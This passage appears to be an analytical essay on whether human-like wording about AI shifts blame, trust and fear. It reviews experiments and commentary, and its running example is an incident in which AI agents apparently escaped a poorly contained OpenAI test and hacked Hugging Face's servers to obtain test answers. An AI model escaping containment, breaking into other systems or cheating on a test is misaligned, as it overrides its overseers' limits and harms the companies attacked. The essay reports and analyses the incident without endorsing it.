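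*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies on driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants in all. People blamed whichever party broke a norm, human or machine. In the third study, when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less. That fits the critics' fear, but the parties were a human and a machine working side by side, not a machine and its maker.

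*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. Including the developer in the scenario hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it reduced the responsibility they assigned to the human user.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that the whole worry is misplaced. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, everyone would blame OpenAI, and nobody would first have to argue that the interns had no minds. Goedecke is right about who deserves blame, and the law already holds employers liable for much of what their employees do. But the critics' claim is about how readers will react, and some readers may not think of an AI agent as the company's employee.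 On present evidence, agentive wording probably makes people hold the AI somewhat more responsible, at least if they know little about AI. It is much less certain that they hold the company less responsible as a result.

### Whether it raises trust or fear

Before AI agents began breaking into computer systems, critics mostly worried that human-like wording would make people trust AI too much. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* argues that such language hides AI systems' limitations, and objects even to saying that a chatbot makes "mistakes".

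Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested how human-like descriptions affect people's choices between products. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health services or two self-driving vehicles, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one product, picked at random, described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. They then chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better results.

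Overall, the human-like descriptions did no better than the plain ones. The exception, in the first of the two studies, was descriptions that used verbs such as "know" and "decide" to describe the product as thinking. When participants said which product they would trust for themselves, they chose these in 363 of 642 cases (57 per cent). Inie and colleagues concluded that the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like language mattered more than whether the language was human-like.

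The method can't show how much participants trusted either product, because they had to pick one even if they distrusted both. Several said they had chosen the lesser of two evils. The descriptions also promoted products that worked, whereas a reader who learns that an agent "decided" to break into a company's servers has little reason to trust it more.

Changing the product itself may have more effect than changing its description. Epstein and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. Macrine (2026) hypothesises that, because only living people could hold a fluent conversation until recently, our brains treat fluency as a sign of a person even when we know better. She predicts that people will respond to how human-like a system seems in use, whatever they believe about it. If she is right, careful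 wording in newspapers will do little to change how someone who talks to a chatbot every day responds to it.

However, not all language from a machine has this effect. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of drivers with smart assistants, in which judgements of responsibility did not depend on whether the assistant warned the driver in words or by vibrating the steering wheel. Both signals conveyed the same simple warning, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that explains itself at length.

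Weatherby blames misleading language for a "drumbeat of fear and panic", but none of these experiments measured fear. Nor did any test Seth's worry about legal rights by asking participants whether an AI system deserved them. Researchers could easily test both by giving people either Patel's account or a version of the same events without "felt", "giddy" and "death", then asking how frightened they were, whether they thought the agents were conscious, and whether it would be wrong to switch them off. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review 21 concerns about seeing AI as human-like, and argue that the scientific study of AI systems should include how language shapes people's impressions of them.

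### Whether avoiding it makes people underestimate the systems

Shevlin and roon think avoiding human-like language is now the greater danger. According to roon, picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people for the future better than the alternatives. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to accept the implications of the Hugging Face incident, although it was the first publicly known attack of its kind that AI agents had planned and carried out by themselves.

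Goedecke makes the most detailed case for describing the agents in human terms. He grants that the incident can be explained by saying either that the agents worked together towards their goals or that they were algorithms whose training led them to certain actions. But he argues that the first explanation also covers the division between planners and executors, the agents that worked for the collective without immediate benefit to themselves, and the ones that argued or refused. Someone who thinks of the agents as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each. He adds that people who thought of AI in human terms were writing about coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009.

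Goedecke is right that talk of goals predicts more than "it's only a program", which is compatible with anything a computer might do. But "it's like a person" has a similar weakness. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so the comparison fits both the agents that helped and the ones that didn't. It would also have led many readers to expect the agents to resist being shut down, when some of them apparently accepted it to help the others. Goedecke's own example, "Stockfish is trying to protect its king", is more useful because it specifies a particular goal without requiring Stockfish to be like a person in any other respect.

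The experiments on blame, credit and trust don't show whether the wording of news reports makes readers underestimate AI, because their participants didn't predict what a system would do. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that ascribing beliefs to capable models helps trained observers predict the models' decisions, but newspaper readers may draw quite different conclusions from the same words.

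An experiment could give three groups the same facts about an incident, described in terms of the agents' design, in terms of their goals, or in Patel's style. Each group would then predict whether the agents looked for another route when one was closed, whether they stopped once they had the answers, and whether they attacked other companies that had nothing they needed. If Shevlin is right, the group given the design description should fail to predict the search for another route. If Seth is right, the group given Patel's version should predict attacks that never happened. If both are right, the experiment would favour the plain description in terms of goals.

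### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and suggests that we should care about both kinds of risk and how they are connected. It argues that treating them together would make inefficient specialisation less likely.

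The editorial assumes that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about the other. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about that threat but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already more worried about immediate harms than about the threat to humanity.

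This is good evidence against the claim that frightening stories make individual readers care less about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show whether those stories displace other subjects in newspapers or parliaments. Readers can worry more about everything at once, but front pages have room for only a few stories and committees have time for only a few hearings. To find out, someone would have to count the stories and hearings before and after an event such as the Hugging Face incident.

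Seth and Catalini worry instead that a dramatic story about agents distracts from the weak security at the company that ran them. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines don't test that, because the agents and the weak security are part of the same incident. The incident also had little to do with doomsday. The agents were cheating on a test, which doesn't require general intelligence, and readers can take that seriously without accepting any prediction about human extinction.

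### Rewriting a headline

A newspaper might report the incident as "Rogue AI escapes and hacks tech company". An editor could rewrite the headline to explain what happened in terms of design, goals, or both with the company named.

| Headline | What it lets a reader predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** "Poorly contained AI test reaches Hugging Face's servers" | Another test with the same containment may fail in the same way | The agents were looking for something, and might find another way out if someone closed this one |
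| **Goal pursuit:** "AI agents hack Hugging Face to get test answers" | The agents will try other routes to the answers, and would probably have stayed put if they already had them | Who built the agents, who set the test and who was supposed to contain them |
| **Both:** "OpenAI failed to contain agents that hacked Hugging Face for test answers" | All of the above, and who has to fix the problem | Whether OpenAI was careless, and whether the agents had any record of a rule against it |

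Readers can learn from the word "rogue" in the original headline that the AI did something it shouldn't have, but not what it was trying to achieve. They therefore can't predict, for example, whether it would attack a bank next or stop.

The first rewrite is closest to what Krishnan seems to want. It would suit an ordinary software fault, such as a backup program that copies files to the wrong server, but here it would encourage a manager to close one gap and consider the matter settled. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* similarly describes the security sceptics' version of events as an ordinary failure caused by a poor sandbox, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. That version could be true without explaining why the agents went looking for the gap.

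The second rewrite corrects this but doesn't identify anyone for readers to hold to account. Unlike the first, it also suggests an experiment, which is to supply the answers and see whether the agents still leave. Even so, it would be just as accurate if the agents had no feelings.

The third headline is the best. It follows Salvaggio's advice to use both stances, and the part of the Associated Press guidance about who built the system. The 2026 experiments on causality give some reason to think it would work, since participants who saw the AI as a main cause still held the developer responsible. But those participants read longer stories, and none of the experiments described here compared headlines like these. A comparison would need four versions, varying whether the AI is the doer and whether the company is named. Readers should rate each party separately as well as divide the blame.

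The phrase "failed to contain" needs separate evidence. It is accurate here because the agents got out, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's researchers didn't catch them in time. But some readers will take it to mean negligence. If a company had taken every reasonable precaution, a fairer headline would be "Agents get past OpenAI's safeguards and hack Hugging Face for test answers".

An editor might instead avoid using agentive verbs for the AI and write "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face". That names the company, but it suggests that someone at OpenAI ordered the attack. Matthew Kenney's complaint that human-like language shifts blame from companies prompted Shevlin's warning. Kenney's own wording, "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF", is better because it names the company and still attributes the hacking to the system.
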